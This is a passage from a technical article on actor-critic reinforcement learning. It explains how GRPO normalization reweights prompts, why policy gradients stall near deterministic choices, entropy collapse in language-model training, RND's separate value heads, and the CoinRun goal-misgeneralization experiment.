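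The extreme case is a batch with one state, two actions and no noise. If the better action has probability p, the standard deviation σ of the advantages is the gap between the actions' values multiplied by √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by σ removes the size of the gap, so an action that is better by 0.001 gets the same push as one that is better by 1. As p approaches 1, σ shrinks towards zero, so the division scales the advantages up by a growing factor. If β is below about 1.5, the entropy bonus cannot stop the actor from becoming deterministic. Real batches mix many states and noisy returns, which keeps σ from shrinking this far.

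### Normalizing within groups of attempts

GRPO usually normalizes rewards separately for each prompt. It subtracts the average reward of the group of answers, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Because each prompt has its own divisor, the division changes how much different tasks count.

Suppose an answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and the model's success rate on a prompt is p. The standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)). With very large groups, the average update for the prompt is

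E[(r − p) ∇log π] / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p).

The first step holds because subtracting the baseline p doesn't change the average gradient, and the average of r∇log π is the gradient of the success rate. The second follows from the chain rule, since the derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The actor therefore optimizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over all prompts, not the average success rate. Davis and Recht (2025) derived this in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives a similar proof.

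The new objective puts extra weight on prompts that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. But real groups are small, and a group whose answers are all right or all wrong produces no update. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) gives the probability of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate and G is the number of answers. The table shows each prompt's weight relative to a prompt with a 50% success rate. The column for 16 answers uses Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups, which already accounts for groups that produce no update.

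| Success rate | Weight with very large groups | Weight with 16 answers | Chance that 16 answers give no update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | Less than 0.01% |
| 10% or 90% | 1.67 | 1.47 | 19% |
| 1% or 99% | 5.03 | 1.93 | 85% |

With 16 answers, very hard and very easy prompts still get extra weight, but much less than the arcsine formula implies.

Whether this changes the optimum depends on what the policy can represent. Davis and Recht note that if the model can learn to answer every prompt correctly, that policy is best under either objective, and the arcsine can affect only how training reaches it. If the model has to compromise between tasks, the two objectives can disagree. Suppose one policy solves each of two tasks 60% of the time, while another always solves the first task and solves the second 18% of the time. The first policy has the higher average success rate, 60% against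 59%. But its average on the arcsine objective is 1.77, compared with 2.01 for the second policy, so an actor trained on this objective would favour the second policy.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine, or any similar transformation, to the plain success rate. Other weights lead to other objectives. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation makes the objective approximately the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), which favours extreme success rates even more strongly than the arcsine does.

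The choice of prompts can alter the objective in the same way. If developers select prompts according to the model's success rate, they multiply each prompt's weight by its chance of selection. *DAPO* uses a milder method, dynamic sampling, which discards groups where all the answers are right or all are wrong and draws new prompts until the batch is full. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this biases training towards problems of medium difficulty. But the discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the update, so discarding them mainly makes each update larger. The bias comes mostly from using small groups of a fixed size.

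Evidence is mixed on whether dynamic sampling helps. In *DAPO*, adding it after all the other changes raised the AIME score from 42 to 50. Lian trained models on Countdown, a number puzzle, and got the best overall results from *DAPO*'s method without dynamic sampling.

### Removing the divisors

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. It still subtracts the group's average reward. This average includes the answer's own reward, but as with a batch, that only rescales the average update.

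Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each answer's contribution by its length. In standard GRPO, this division gives a correct answer of 100 tokens ten times as large an update per token as a correct one of 1,000 tokens, which favours short correct answers. But a longer wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token, so the model can learn to write longer answers when it is likely to be wrong, although nothing in the reward favours length.

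Agents with a critic can have the same problem. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO for language models and found that all of them divided the loss by the length of the answer, although PPO's published objective doesn't. This averaging makes the actor's objective depend on answer length, while an accurate critic would predict only the reward.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with standard GRPO and found that its answers kept getting longer even when the reward had almost stopped improving. With Dr. GRPO, wrong answers were substantially shorter, and accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems was about the same. The change in length fits the explanation about dividing by length, but because Dr. GRPO removes both divisors at once, the experiment does not show what dividing by the standard deviation contributed.

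Reweighting tasks could also affect whether an actor learns a proxy. If the proxy fails on a few training tasks, an actor that follows it will very rarely succeed on them. With groups of 16, dividing by the group's standard deviation would then roughly double those tasks' weight in the actor's update, as long as some attempts succeed.

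## Why the actor stops learning once its choices are nearly fixed

The plain policy gradient shrinks as an action's probability approaches 0 or 1, so an actor that has nearly settled on one action learns slowly even without clipping. Clipping slows it further. The critic's update is not scaled down in this way, so the critic can keep learning from experience that barely changes the actor.

### The expected update to a logit

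Researchers call the actor's preference scores logits. Under a softmax, raising the logit of action a increases π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers the probability of every other action b at the rate π(a)π(b). With the action values held fixed, the state's expected return therefore changes at the rate

π(a)(1 − π(a)) Q(a) − Σ_{b≠a} π(a)π(b) Q(b) = π(a) [Q(a) − Σ_b π(b)Q(b)] = π(a)A(a).

If there are two actions and the better one has probability p, its advantage is (1 − p) times the action gap. The expected update to its logit is then p(1 − p) times the gap. The table shows this for cell 3 of the corridor, with a step size of 1 and the gap fixed at 0.171.

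| Probability of stepping right | Advantage of a right step | Change in "right" logit after a right step | Change after a left step | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.086 | +0.043 | +0.043 | +0.043 |
| 90% | 0.017 | +0.0017 | +0.139 | +0.015 |
| 99% | 0.0017 | +0.00002 | +0.168 | +0.0017 |

The average change falls for two reasons. Steps to the right have almost no effect because their advantage tends to zero. An action that the actor nearly always takes can't be much better than the actor's average. Steps to the left still have a large effect, but the actor rarely takes them. When the actor goes right 99% of the time, the 1% of steps that go left provide 99% of the average update.

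This slowdown does no harm if right is the better action, because the actor has little left to learn. But p(1 − p) is the same for p = 0.01 as for p = 0.99, so an actor that is almost always wrong learns as slowly as one that is almost always right. Suppose the rewards change so that left becomes better by 0.171. An actor that starts out stepping right 90% of the time needs about 40 average updates before it is equally likely to step either way. One that starts at 99% needs about 320, and one that starts at 99.9% needs about 3,000.

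### What the critic can still learn

The critic's update is proportional to its prediction error, however certain the actor is. In the earlier example, the agent starts in cell 1 and the coin appears at random in cell 3, 4 or 5. If the critic ignores the coin, its best prediction in cell 2 is the average return, about 0.90, which is often wrong by nearly 0.1.

These errors stay about the same size when the probability of stepping right rises from 90% to 99.9%, and they keep training the critic to use the coin's position. Over the same range, the actor's average update becomes about 90 times smaller for a given action gap. The remaining updates also can't distinguish "step right" from "step towards the coin", because both rules give the same action on the way to the coin.

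The critic has this advantage only where returns vary, so it has none in the original corridor, where the coin is always in cell 5. Once the actor's choices are nearly fixed, the critic's data is also limited, because the agent no longer visits states off its usual route. If the actor and critic share layers, the critic will probably cause most of the later changes to those layers.

### When the proxy fails during training

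A rare episode in which the proxy fails can produce a large advantage, but only if the agent tries the better action. Suppose the agent starts in cell 3 and the coin is in cell 1 in one episode out of 100. As in the earlier example, the agent keeps going in the direction of its first step, so when the coin is in cell 1, going left earns 0.9 and going right earns nothing. The actor steps right 99% of the time.

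An accurate critic predicts a return of 0.009 in these rare episodes. If the agent goes left, the advantage is 0.891, and a single update raises the probability of going left from 1% to nearly 6%. If it goes right, as it usually does, the advantage is −0.009 and the logit for "right" falls by only 0.00009. The agent goes left in one of these rare episodes about once in every 10,000 episodes overall.

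A critic that still relies on the wall would predict 0.9 and have an error of −0.9 each time the agent walked right and found nothing. The actor would receive the same −0.9 as an advantage estimate, but its update multiplies that estimate by 1 − p, which is 0.01, so the logit would fall by only 0.009. The same error can therefore correct the critic quickly while leaving the actor almost unchanged.

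### How long a plateau can last

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) examines how long an actor can stay stuck even when its updates are exact, without sampling noise. In one example, three actions gave rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. An actor that started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% was close to the best policy after 100 updates. When it started with 1%, 5% and 94% instead, it needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best action.

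The formula π(a)A(a) explains the difference. At the second starting point, the average reward is about 0.15, so both of the better actions have large advantages. But the second-best action is five times as likely as the best one, so its logit rises more than four times as fast. Once that action dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9. The best action then has an advantage of only about 0.1 and a very small probability, so its logit barely rises.

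Mei and colleagues proved that the actor does eventually reach the best policy. In problems with a single state, its shortfall in reward after t updates is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the actor ever gives the best action. If that probability falls to 0.1%, the bound is 1,000,000/t. They also proved that the shortfall cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/t in the long run.

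Later work showed that the constant in such a bound can be very large. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed problems with many states where the number of updates needed is at least the number of states raised to a power that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). This can happen even with exact gradients and a favourable starting policy. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) shows that even a problem with a single state can have a long plateau, whose length can grow in proportion to the number of actions.

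Entropy bonuses speed up convergence in the analysis by Mei and colleagues, but they don't remove the flat regions. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody had proved that softmax policies with an entropy bonus always converge in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The paper proves such a guarantee after replacing both the softmax and the entropy bonus with alternatives based on a different measure of randomness. The proof covers only policies that store separate numbers for each state, not neural networks.

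Li and colleagues and *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* both use specially constructed problems to show that an actor can stay on a plateau for a very long time. They do not show that this is typical.

### Ray interference

An actor that shares parameters between situations can get worse at a rare or difficult situation while it improves at another. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analysed the simplest case, with two situations and two actions. Each situation rewards a different action, as in a corridor where the coin is sometimes on the right and sometimes on the left.

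Let J₁ be the probability of going right when the coin is on the right, and J₂ the probability of going left when it is on the left. The actor has one parameter for each situation and a third that favours the same direction in both. If the two situations are equally common, J₁ changes at the rate

2[J₁(1 − J₁)]² − J₁(1 − J₁) J₂(1 − J₂),

and the formula for J₂ is the same with the two swapped. The first term is the progress that the actor makes from its own successes in that situation. The second is the damage from updates in the other situation, which push the shared parameter the opposite way.

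If J₁ is 0.5 and J₂ is 0.1, J₁ rises at a rate of about 0.10 while J₂ falls at a rate of about 0.006. Once the actor has mastered the first situation, its updates there shrink and stop interfering with the second. But by then J₂ is lower than at the start, and the actor must learn from very few successes to improve it, so the total reward plateaus.

In supervised learning, where the algorithm is told the correct action, the factor J(1 − J) in each gradient becomes 1 − J, which is largest when the learner is almost always wrong. Reinforcement learning has the extra factor J because the actor can learn from a correct action only when it samples one.

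About 20% of simulations that started from low performance passed through a plateau, where total performance rose at a rate of 0.00001 or less. Using a separate network for each of the two situations, or training on data from random actions, eliminated these plateaus. With eight situations, actors typically learned the last few one at a time, and each plateau lasted far longer than the one before.

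If "coin on the left" is the weaker situation, an actor could plausibly acquire a habit of going right in this way, even though some training episodes penalize it. Critics may also have this problem to some degree. Schaul and colleagues suggested that bootstrapping could make predictions improve fastest in states whose targets are already accurate. They also cautioned that many deep reinforcement learning systems show no visible plateaus, perhaps because common training techniques happen to prevent them.

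More recently, *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on 256 problems that the model could almost never solve, either alone or together with 256 easier ones. Adding the easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but progress then stalled at a lower level than with the hard problems alone.

They also trained on just one hard problem. The model typically got no reward until it solved the problem once by chance, and then it improved quickly. When they added an unrelated easy problem, the model soon mastered the easy one and stopped improving on the hard one. A closely related easy problem did less harm, but the model still took many more steps to learn the hard problem than when it trained on that problem alone.

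Entropy bonuses did not help, because they made the model's choices increasingly random without making more of the hard problems solvable. Showing the model the beginning of a human-written solution during some attempts did help. The model then sampled correct answers that it could learn from, and the improvement carried over to attempts without the hint. This fits the explanation that the model had lacked successful attempts, not the ability to learn from them.

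*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which learning some problems made models worse at others, and training concentrated on problems the models could already solve. Its remedy is to train only on problems with low success rates.

### Vanishing gradients without certainty

An actor can also stop learning while its choices are still varied. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that, for a given prompt,

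length of the expected gradient ≤ 6Lκs^(2/3),

where s is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's answers, L is the length of an answer, and κ measures how strongly the model's logits respond to changes in its parameters. If nearly all the answers that the model is likely to give earn the same reward, s is close to zero and so is the gradient. It makes no difference whether the model always gives one bad answer or chooses at random among a thousand equally bad ones. The same bound holds for PPO at the start of each batch.

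Of seven text-generation datasets, three contained many such prompts. On one of the three, a set of questions about stories, PPO reached an average training reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 when the model first trained on examples of correct answers. Without this first step, higher learning rates, more random sampling and entropy bonuses did not raise the reward above 0.10.

These results could have come from poor sampling, since a language model can produce far too many answers to try. Razin and colleagues therefore ran experiments on classification tasks with few enough labels to calculate the expected gradient exactly. They first trained networks to spread their probability over several labels for each input, then rewarded a single label. When that label was not one the network had learned to give, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised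 learning on the same inputs succeeded quickly.

In a simplified linear model, the time reinforcement learning needs provably grows at least in proportion to 1/s², while supervised learning needs time at most proportional to log(1/s). Optimizers that rescale the gradient don't solve this, because they rescale it for the whole batch, so the affected inputs still contribute the same tiny share.

A critic's training is closer to the supervised case, because a critic can still learn from prompts whose answers all earn the same reward.

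*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) extends the result to learned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can make learning arbitrarily slow if it gives similar scores to the answers the actor tends to produce. The same reward model may work well for one language model and badly for another.

Razin and colleagues regarded nearly deterministic choices as a special case of their theorem and thought them unlikely to matter for language models, whose outputs are usually varied. Later experiments showed that reinforcement learning can itself remove much of that variety.

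### Entropy collapse

Researchers call this loss of variety entropy collapse. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems, without entropy bonuses. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. After 800 updates, both figures were above 90%.

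They derived an approximate formula for the change in entropy in each state:

change in entropy ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), π(a)A(a)).

Here η is the step size and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when more likely actions tend to receive larger updates. In cell 3, if the actor steps right 90% of the time and right is better by 0.171, one average update with a step size of 1 lowers the entropy by about 0.006. The update would raise the entropy by about as much if left were better by 0.171.

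Entropy therefore falls when the actions the actor already favors turn out to be better, and rises when a rare action does. In the experiment that measured it, the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was higher for easier prompts. An actor whose early habit works in most training episodes would likewise become more likely to repeat it, whether the habit is "get the coin" or "go right".

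Cui and colleagues also found that a simple curve linked entropy H to performance R:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

with constants a and b fitted for each model and dataset. For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted performance over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. The curve implies a ceiling of b − a, which the model reaches when its entropy is zero. Limiting updates to the tokens with the highest covariance kept entropy higher and improved performance, which suggests that the ceiling comes partly from the training method. But they noted that studies using other models or data from other policies had found different patterns.

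Later studies add several causes to this account. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) implies that reinforcing a successful answer that was already fairly likely lowers entropy, while penalizing a fairly likely answer raises it. Entropy therefore normally collapses once positive advantages dominate. Clipping also contributes, as Park and colleagues found with random rewards. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including premature confidence at a few important decision points.

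Collapse also removes the comparison that methods such as GRPO make between several answers to the same prompt. *STARE* (2026) describes the answers in a group becoming alike, which limits how many training steps can still improve the model.

Low entropy alone is a poor measure of how much an actor has deteriorated. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with more severe entropy collapse were worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. But *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six training objectives at two model sizes and found that entropy did not consistently indicate which models reasoned more accurately. The models were also generally less certain in their incorrect answers than in their correct ones.

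Yu and colleagues therefore distinguish losing alternative wordings of one solution from losing alternative correct solutions. A similar distinction applies to proxies. An actor loses little by settling on one of two equally short routes to the coin. But if it settles on "go right" before any episode has placed the coin away from the wall, it will rarely try the steps that could later correct it.

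## Agents with separate value heads for exploration and task reward

Rewarding an actor for reaching unfamiliar states can keep it from settling on a policy too early. Researchers call this bonus an intrinsic reward, because the training program generates it, and call the task's reward extrinsic. Like the entropy bonus, it adds a term to what the actor optimizes. Some agents also have a separate critic output for each reward, so the actor and part of the critic have different objectives by design.

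In a small environment, the algorithm can count visits and give the agent a bonus of 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. The bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Counting doesn't work in most video games, because the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice.

### How random network distillation measures novelty

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the count with the prediction error of a neural network. Random network distillation (RND) works as follows:

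1. A target network with random, permanently fixed weights turns each screen into a list of numbers. The numbers have no particular meaning.
2. A predictor network trains on the screens the agent has seen, learning to output the same numbers as the target network.
3. After each step, the algorithm pays a bonus equal to the squared difference between the two networks' outputs for the new screen.
4. The algorithm divides the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of intrinsic returns, which keeps its scale similar across games and over time.

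Networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the bonus is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks as they become familiar. Burda and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on images of zeros mixed with varying numbers of images of another digit. The predictor's error on new images of the other digit was smaller when it had trained on more examples of that digit.

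An agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict the next screen can keep earning it forever from anything random, such as a television showing static. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Random network distillation (RND) instead bases the bonus on how badly a predictor matches the output of a fixed, randomly initialized target network. This avoids randomness in the prediction target, because the target network always gives the same output for the same screen.

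Burda and colleagues saw a version of the noisy TV problem in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. An agent that received a bonus for failing to predict features of the next screen kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so the network couldn't predict which room the agent would end up in. The agent scored 400 on average, compared with 8,152 for RND.

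### Why the critic has two value heads

RND trains its actor with PPO, and its critic has two output layers, called value heads. The extrinsic head learns to predict the return from the game's rewards, and the intrinsic head learns to predict the return from the novelty bonus.

The extrinsic return is episodic, so it stops when the game is over, while the intrinsic return is non-episodic and continues into the next game. If the extrinsic return also continued, the agent could collect a reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat this forever. To explain why the intrinsic return continues, Burda and colleagues compare the agent to a player who attempts a difficult jump to reach a possible secret room. If game over cut off all future novelty, the jump would look far too risky, even though a player who fails only has to replay familiar parts of the game. Agents trained on the bonus alone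 found more rooms when their intrinsic return was non-episodic.

The heads also use different discount factors, 0.999 for extrinsic reward and 0.99 for intrinsic reward. A game reward 500 steps away therefore keeps about 61% of its value, while a novelty bonus at the same distance keeps less than 1%. Raising the extrinsic discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved scores, but also raising the intrinsic one to 0.999 made them worse.

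The algorithm calculates an advantage estimate for each kind of reward, using λ = 0.95 for both. It then combines them with the weights Burda and colleagues chose:

A = 2A_E + A_I

Here A_E is the extrinsic advantage and A_I is the intrinsic one. The actor learns only from the sum.

Two value heads are necessary if the exploration and task returns have different end points or discount factors, but having two heads doesn't seem to improve performance in itself. When both returns were episodic and had the same discount factor, an agent with a single head for the combined reward did slightly better than one with two heads.

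### When the bonus outweighs the task

Suppose the agent is at a junction. A familiar corridor on the right leads to a coin, and an unexplored room is on the left. The actor currently chooses each direction half the time.

| Step | Extrinsic advantage | Intrinsic advantage | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, towards the coin | +0.2 | −0.5 | 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
| Left, into the new room | −0.2 | +0.5 | 2 × (−0.2) + 0.5 = +0.1 |

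The extrinsic advantage is higher for stepping right, but the actor becomes less likely to do so. The actor and the extrinsic head favour different outcomes because the designers trained the head on task reward alone and the actor on a weighted sum that includes the exploration bonus. RND is the clearest case of divergence by design because neither head has made an error, the environment is familiar, and no proxy is involved.

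The critic as a whole matches the actor's objective, since twice the extrinsic prediction plus the intrinsic prediction gives the value of what the actor is optimizing. As the actor goes left more often, it earns less task reward, so the correct extrinsic prediction for the junction falls by up to 0.2.

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar conflict in a game called "random coin". The agent and a coin start at random places in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares. Reaching the coin earns 1 and ends the episode. The best policy for the task reward alone takes the shortest path to the coin. With the novelty bonus added, the best policy avoids the coin and visits every other square, so it earns no task reward. The conflict exists only because the coin ends the episode; otherwise, an agent could take the coin first and then explore.

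Agent57 chooses actions by comparing learned action values, so it has no policy-gradient actor. It learns 32 policies that give the exploration bonus different weights, including zero. In an earlier version, a single network predicted the combined value for every policy. As the largest bonus weight grew, the policy with no bonus increasingly failed to reach the coin in a test task. Using separate networks for extrinsic and intrinsic value largely solved this. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which describes Agent57's successor, explains that the split stops the two kinds of training update from interfering with each other.

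An agent sometimes does better by choosing actions that its extrinsic head values less. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key opens only one door. To finish the level, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors and give up the immediate rewards for opening easier ones. If the agent has never finished the level, its extrinsic head would assign a higher value to spending the keys. Burda and colleagues found that the novelty bonus for saving them was too small to make up the difference, so the agent rarely tried it.

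### What happens as novelty fades

As the agent explores the room on the left, the predictor's errors there shrink and so does the bonus. In the junction example, the actor's preference switches once the intrinsic advantage of a right step shrinks from −0.5 to −0.4. If the bonus disappears, the weighted sum for a right step is +0.4 and the actor again learns to go towards the coin. The extrinsic head and the actor then favour the same outcome.

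This fading can be a problem for exploration. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists it as one of RND's two serious drawbacks, because the predictor may eventually generalize so well that the signal disappears.

An actor can also keep exploring after it stops being useful, because an actor whose choices are nearly fixed learns slowly. If it was going left 99% of the time when the bonus vanished, its average update would be about 25 times smaller than if it were choosing each direction equally often. If training stopped soon afterwards, the actor would still explore a room with nothing new in it.

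A small exploration bonus can also keep shaping behaviour where the task reward doesn't favour any action. Burda and colleagues found that once their agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, according to the extrinsic head, it often began interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They called this "dancing with skulls" and suggested that such states stayed novel because they were hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

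The weighted sum makes this behaviour less surprising. If the agent expects no further task reward whatever it does, every extrinsic advantage is near zero, and even a tiny intrinsic advantage determines the direction of the update. The non-episodic intrinsic return may have contributed too, by reducing how much return the agent loses at a game over.

Some environments also never run out of novelty. According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a persistent exploration bonus can keep an agent exploring what it already understands and bias its final policy.

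### Constraining the bonus

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compared PPO with and without RND's bonus on 61 Atari games. Averaged over games, the probability that a run with the bonus beat a run without it was 0.49. The bonus helped a lot in Montezuma's Revenge but hurt in games such as James Bond, where rewards are easier to find.

They proposed a constraint that the actor may maximize the combined reward only if it still earns as much task reward as the best policy for the task. Nobody knows how much that best policy would earn, so their algorithm, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses it for comparison. The main policy trains on

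(1 + α) × extrinsic reward + intrinsic reward,

where α is a number that the algorithm adjusts during training. When the main policy earns less task reward than the comparison policy, α rises and the task counts for more. When it earns more, α falls and the agent can explore more freely. In the junction example, the actor would start to favour the coin once 1 + α exceeded 2.5.

Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO in a simple maze with a task reward at the top. Objects appeared at random places along the bottom corridor in every episode, so they stayed novel. They distracted the ordinary RND agent, which did worse than an agent with no bonus. EIPO did better than both. Its α fell at first, then rose after the agent found the task reward.

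On the Atari games, the probability that EIPO beat PPO without a bonus was 0.65. In the games where RND's bonus was useful, EIPO did about as well as the best RND variant. The probability that it beat a version that reduced the bonus on a fixed schedule was 0.59. In the game Carnival, EIPO's score jumped late in training as α fell and the bonus gained influence, which conflicts with the assumption behind a fixed schedule that exploration matters most at the start.

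EIPO's gains were less consistent with a different novelty bonus, and the comparison policy may be far from the best one. The constraint applies to the policy's total task reward, so the actor can still move away from an action with a positive extrinsic advantage.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADOPS, which instead adjusts the bonus for individual actions. ADOPS uses separate critic estimates of extrinsic and intrinsic value to check whether the bonus would change which action is preferred. If so, it changes the bonus just enough to prevent this. With the numbers from the junction, it would add 0.1 to the bonus for stepping right and subtract slightly more than 0.1 from the bonus for stepping left. The weighted advantage of a right step would then be zero, and that of a left step just below zero.

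Forbes and colleagues proved that ADOPS, given exact values, leaves the best policies for the task unchanged. A real agent has only its critic's estimates, so errors in the extrinsic head could lead to the wrong correction. ADOPS still did better than plain RND in Montezuma's Revenge, while three earlier methods with similar guarantees did not. One of them subtracts the accumulated bonus at the end of each episode, so the bonus cancels out much as it does in potential-based shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places ADOPS among methods that go beyond potential-based shaping.

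Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, doubt that guaranteeing an unchanged best policy is the right aim, because training may still fail to find that policy. They extended EIPO's approach to hand-written rewards that guide a robot towards its task, and required the actor to do at least as well on the task as a policy trained on those guiding rewards alone. The actor again learns from a weighted sum of two advantages. Their method outperformed ordinary PPO on standard robot benchmarks, and it often performed well with guiding rewards written by non-experts.

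### Methods that have surpassed RND

RND was the first method to beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Its best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. RND's exploration bonus made little difference in some other games, such as Gravitar and Solaris. Agent57 later became the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set.

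Methods that do not train a policy on a novelty bonus have reached much higher scores in Montezuma's Revenge. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) introduced Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It restores the simulator to one of these situations, explores from there with random actions, and adds any new situations to the archive. It then trains a policy to reproduce the best routes reliably.

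Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, used RND's prediction error differently. Their method, GowU, runs many copies of the game with mostly random actions. When a copy fails, the program resets it to the state of the surviving copy with the highest score, breaking ties with RND's error, which measures novelty. Exploration failed without this measure. The program then trains a policy with PPO on the game's own rewards, starting near the end of the successful routes and working backwards.

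| Method | Average score in Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| RND | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 |
| GowU | 196,312 |
| Go-Explore with game-specific information | 1,731,645 |

The highest score exceeds the human world record of 1.2 million, but that version of Go-Explore used information such as the room number and the agent's coordinates. GowU and these versions of Go-Explore also needed to reset the simulator to earlier states, which is usually impractical outside simulation.

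GowU uses novelty to choose which experience to collect, but does not include it in the final actor's objective. When that actor trains, a step towards the coin earns the same reward however novel the alternative is, so the conflict at the junction does not arise.

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes Wayfarer, an agent that keeps intrinsic rewards and task reward separate without resets. One network learns skills, such as crossing a room, from intrinsic rewards. The main network learns from task reward alone and chooses between these skills and ordinary actions based on predicted task reward. Once started, a skill still acts to maximize its own intrinsic reward. On ten especially difficult Atari games, Wayfarer achieved the best results of any agent that learns from a single stream of play.

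### Why this is not goal misgeneralization

With RND, the designers wrote the bonus into the actor's objective and chose its weight, whereas in goal misgeneralization nobody specified the goal that the agent learns. An RND actor that leaves the coin to explore a new room is doing what its training rewarded. The designers can predict the conflict from the two advantages and their weights, and can remove it by setting the bonus weight to zero and continuing to train.

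If the bonus fails to produce the exploration the designers wanted, the problem is closer to a badly designed reward. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example with a machine whose alarm may ring one day. At the start, the agent can either learn whether the alarm will ever ring, after which a display goes blank, or keep the display producing random digits and colours. The paper proves that, over 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes a certain count-based bonus keeps the display on and never asks about the alarm. Such a policy seeks novelty, which the designers chose as an imperfect proxy for useful information.

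An agent with two value heads can still misgeneralize, because both the actor and the extrinsic head can rely on a proxy such as the end wall. If such an agent later ignored a coin that someone had moved, researchers would have to rule out lasting effects of the exploration bonus before attributing the failure to misgeneralization.

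## An experiment in which actor and critic favoured different outcomes

In the best-known experiment on this subject, Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward comes from a coin, and then changed the game's levels. Neither the actor nor the critic followed the coin. The actor kept moving right, while the critic's predictions were highest beside the wall at the end of the level. The agent received no novelty bonus, so exploration can't explain the disagreement.

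### How the agent learned to play

CoinRun is a side-scrolling platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Collecting the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The rest of the layout varied across 100,000 generated levels, so the agent had to learn to run and jump well rather than repeat one sequence of moves.

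The actor and critic shared a network that processed the image, and each had its own layers on top. They received one frame at a time and had no memory, so the critic had to predict the return from the current frame alone. Training lasted 200 million steps, with γ = 0.999, λ = 0.95 and a small entropy bonus.

The researchers then placed the coin at random reachable points in the test levels. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The coin had a slight effect on the actor. The agent missed it somewhat less often than the researchers calculated an agent would if the coin were invisible and could be hit only by accident.

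### What raised the critic's predictions

During training, the coin and the end of the level always appeared on the screen together. Moving the coin produces two kinds of screen the agent has never seen: the end of a level without a coin, and an earlier part of a level with one.

| Screen | Seen in training? | Prediction if the critic relies on the coin | Prediction if it relies on the end of the level |
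|---|---|---|---|
| End of level, coin visible | Yes | High | High |
| End of level, no coin | No | Lower | High |
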